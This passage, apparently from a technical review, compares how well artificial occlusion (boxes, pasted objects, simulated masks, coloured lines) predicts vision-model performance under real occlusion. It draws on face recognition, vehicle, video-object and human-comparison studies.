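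The same method had scored at least 99% with sunglasses on AR, so sunglasses alone can't explain the fall to 81.0%. Failed alignment accounts for some of it, even though Zhou and colleagues aligned each photograph to training images of the correct person. A working system wouldn't know the correct person in advance and might do worse. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy with the failed alignments removed, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the fall comes from hidden pixels and how much from misplaced ones.

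### Real and simulated masks on the same people

Damer, Boutros and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Face Recognition*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They asked 48 people to record themselves at home with and without face masks, then drew artificial masks on the unmasked pictures. Four recognition systems and 12 people experienced in biometrics judged whether two pictures showed the same person. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common.

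| | No mask | Simulated mask | Real mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial system | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| ArcFace | 0.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| SphereFace | 2.5% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| VGGFace | 2.4% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| People, tightly cropped faces | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| People, wider crop | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Simulated masks were easier in every row, including those for people, so the difference isn't specific to neural networks. Testing with simulated masks correctly identified the two best systems but reversed the order of the two worst. In a 2021 comparison, *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* also found that automatic quality scores were slightly higher for simulated masks.

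Damer and colleagues say that shadows and reflections are hard to simulate. Their simulated masks were also all blue and of one type, while the real ones varied. Half of the real-mask pictures were taken with the room lights on, but the simulated masks were added to pictures taken with the lights off. The test is good evidence that this simulation understates the error, but it doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

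### Share of the object and share of the image

In a photograph of an object, the damage level can mean the share of the image that is damaged or the share of the object. If a car fills a quarter of a photograph, a block covering 20% of the image may hide 80% of the car or none of it. OccludedPASCAL3D+, a widely used set of occluded object photographs, bases its levels on the share of the object that is hidden, with 20–40% at level 1, 40–60% at level 2 and 60–80% at level 3. It is still an artificial test because its occluders are cut-out objects pasted onto the photographs.

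In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026) used these photographs to test a network that estimates which way an object is facing. Its estimate was within 30 degrees of the true direction on 79.8% of unoccluded images, and on 79.5%, 75.4% and 63.0% of images at the three levels of occlusion. They then covered part of the box drawn around each object with a black rectangle. Accuracy was 70.8% with half of the box covered, 44.0% with 70% covered and 20.4% with 80% covered.

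At 70% occlusion, the middle of level 3, the score is 19 points lower with rectangles than with pasted objects. This difference may have little to do with realism, because a rectangle that covers 70% of an object's box can hide much more than 70% of the object. The rectangle always covers the centre of the box, and objects often leave the corners empty.

Hiding the background can affect performance too. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) made a version of their detection test with separate occlusion levels for the object and its surroundings. *PASR* (2026), a study of matching photographs to 3D shapes, reports that one competing model did better on aeroplanes with light occlusion than with none, possibly because the pasted object hid a distracting background.

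Real occlusion is harder to grade because nobody can see the hidden part. Annotators for *COCO-OLAC* (2024), a collection of everyday scenes, estimated the extent of occlusion by eye and used only three levels: none, up to 50% and above 50%. With photographs like these, it is rarely possible to plot a smooth curve of performance against occlusion in steps of 10%.

### Vehicles behind real obstacles

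Kortylewski and colleagues tested the same classes of vehicle under artificial and real occlusion. They trained every network on unoccluded vehicles, then tested it on altered photographs and on ordinary photographs in which something stood in front of the vehicle. These are the accuracies with 60–80% of the vehicle hidden:

| Network | White boxes | Pasted objects | Real occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
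| VGG-16 | 67.9% | 62.2% | 60.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.1% | 58.3% | 71.2% |
| ResNeXt | 68.0% | 55.9% | 75.3% |
| TDAPNet | 82.1% | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| CompositionalNet (ResNeXt) | 90.3% | 83.3% | 87.7% |

TDAPNet, which was designed for occluded objects, beats the ordinary network ResNeXt by 24 points on pasted objects but trails it by 1 point under real occlusion. Someone who chose TDAPNet for its results on pasted objects would have seen no improvement on the real photographs. The CompositionalNet, which matches features to learned parts of an object and assigns the rest to an occluder, keeps a clear lead over ResNeXt in all three columns.

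White boxes predicted the models' ranking under real occlusion better than pasted objects did, even though pasted objects look more realistic. Across all ten models, the rank correlation with accuracy on the real photographs was 0.83 for white boxes and 0.44 for pasted objects. These correlations are rough, because there were only 73 real photographs at this level, which gives each model's accuracy on them a standard error of about 5 points.

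### Real occlusion in video

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* They cropped objects of 23 classes, mostly animals, from video frames and trained 14 models on the unoccluded objects. They tested the models on objects with real occlusion and on unoccluded objects with boxes or other objects pasted over them.

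They conclude that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for ranking models. Their statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the six kinds of occlusion rank the models at random. This is a weak requirement, because five of the six kinds are artificial and could agree with one another without agreeing with the real one. A more direct check is the correlation between each ranking and the ranking under real occlusion, calculated here from their published ranks:

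| Images used to rank the models | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unoccluded | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Black boxes | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| White boxes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Noise boxes | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Pasted objects | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Zebra-print boxes | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Most of the correlations are high, which supports their conclusion. But clean accuracy predicts the ranking about as well as the best artificial test, so the artificial tests added almost nothing for this purpose. The 14 models include several versions of the same networks and range from 67% to 89% in clean accuracy. Artificial occlusion would be more useful if it could separate models with similar clean accuracy, but this comparison gives little evidence of whether it can.

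Zebra-print boxes may have done worst because zebra is one of the 23 classes. With more than half of the object hidden, DeiT scored 72.8% with white boxes and 35.9% with zebra print, while Swin scored 72.2% and 76.2%. The study doesn't list how often each network answered "zebra", which would show whether this explanation is right.

With up to half of the object hidden, the plain vision transformer (ViT) ranked eighth under real occlusion but last under every artificial kind. Its accuracy was 65.9% under real occlusion and 41.1% with white boxes. On a clearer subset of the unoccluded images it scored 67.4%, 12.6 points lower than on the full set, while no other model lost more than 5 points. A fault in processing some of the images may explain this, so ViT's results are poor evidence about vision transformers in general.

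Artificial tests were much worse at predicting the level of accuracy. The best model, a Swin network, scored 59.7% when real occlusion hid more than half of the object, but 73% to 79% with artificial occlusion. Some of this gap probably comes from image quality. On the subset that Kassaw and colleagues filtered to remove small and blurred objects, the same network scored 77.2% under heavy real occlusion, though the filter raised its accuracy on unoccluded objects by less than 5 points. Heavily occluded objects in these videos may often also be small or blurred, and pasting a box onto a sharp picture doesn't reproduce that.

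Kassaw and colleagues also used the filtered subset for a comparison with people. They had twenty people each label 200 of its 552 images, then excluded the two who did worst relative to others on the same images.

| | None hidden | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

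People score about 3 points higher than the Swin network on occluded objects. With 184 images at each level, a gap that small could be due to the choice of images.

### Texture, colour and pattern

Tests with solid boxes can miss weaknesses that other patterns expose. In a further test, Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with grey boxes, lines or grids. People and the Swin network did about equally well when boxes hid much of the object, but people led by about 9 points when lines or grids hid the same share of it. Networks may therefore have more trouble with fences and branches than a block test suggests, although these lines and grids were artificial too.

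Van Woerden and colleagues found a similar effect in their CLIP tests. A ResNet version and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, both had a clean accuracy of 34.8%. When a grey area slid across the image from one side, the area under the curve, divided by clean accuracy, was 72.2% for the ResNet and 74.8% for the transformer. With imitation snow, it was 38.2% and 60.0%. A test with only the sliding edge would have missed nearly all of the transformer's advantage. It is unknown whether that advantage would hold under real snow, because every occluder was flat grey, while real snow varies in brightness, sharpness and transparency.

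The texture of the occluder matters as well. Gijzen and colleagues filled identical masks with foliage, smoke, rubble or plain grey and pasted them over photographs of 196 kinds of car. All four hid the same pixels, so differences in accuracy must come from the fill. Foliage and rubble often drew the network's attention away from the car and lowered accuracy much more than grey did, with smoke in between. This is good evidence that grey blocks are too easy a substitute for foliage, though it doesn't show that pasted foliage is a good substitute for a real hedge. The damage level was also again measured as a share of the image.

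Colour can have opposite effects on people and networks. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew lines over 80 ImageNet photographs in black, in a colour from the object or in a colour from the background. They showed 165 people an occluded picture for 150 milliseconds, then an unoccluded one, and asked whether both showed the same kind of object. People were right 93.0% of the time without lines, 87.4% with black lines, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with background colours. Among the three kinds of line, only the difference between black and background colours was significant at the 5% level.

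Older convolutional networks showed the reverse of the human order, doing worst with black lines and best with background colours. Most of the transformers followed the human order, though the differences were small. Because the networks chose among 1,000 categories, only the order of the colours can be compared with people's results, not the accuracies. A test that uses only black lines would underestimate how well these convolutional networks handle lines that blend into the scene and overestimate how well people do.

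King and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on small photographs with black or coloured patches, then tested it on photographs with coloured patches. Training with black patches raised accuracy from 61.6% to 62.3%, while training with coloured patches raised it to 65.7%. As with Patch Mixing, most of the benefit appeared when the test damage resembled the training damage.

### Occluders that belong to the scene

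A real occluder often belongs to a class that the network could recognize. If a dog stands in front of a cat, a crop around the cat contains a nearly complete dog, but the prediction "dog" is marked wrong. A grey block doesn't introduce a competing class. A real occluder can also help, as when an animal stands in front of another of the same species and provides evidence for the correct class. Kassaw and colleagues could not separate these cases because their source videos don't label them.

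Real occluders also tend to appear with certain classes and in certain places. Scarves cover the lower face, and parked vehicles usually hide one another from the side or from below. A network can learn these patterns from its training photographs, but random placement removes them from the test. Pasting also ignores depth, so a cut-out may be the wrong size for its distance, cast no shadow and look sharp beside a blurred object.

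Photographing the same object from a fixed camera, with and without something in front of it, would keep these features and provide a clean picture for comparison. The experimenter could then paste a grey shape onto the clean picture, over exactly the pixels that the real occluder hid. Both occluded pictures would hide the same part of the object, so any difference in accuracy between them would come from the occluder's appearance and its effects on the light.
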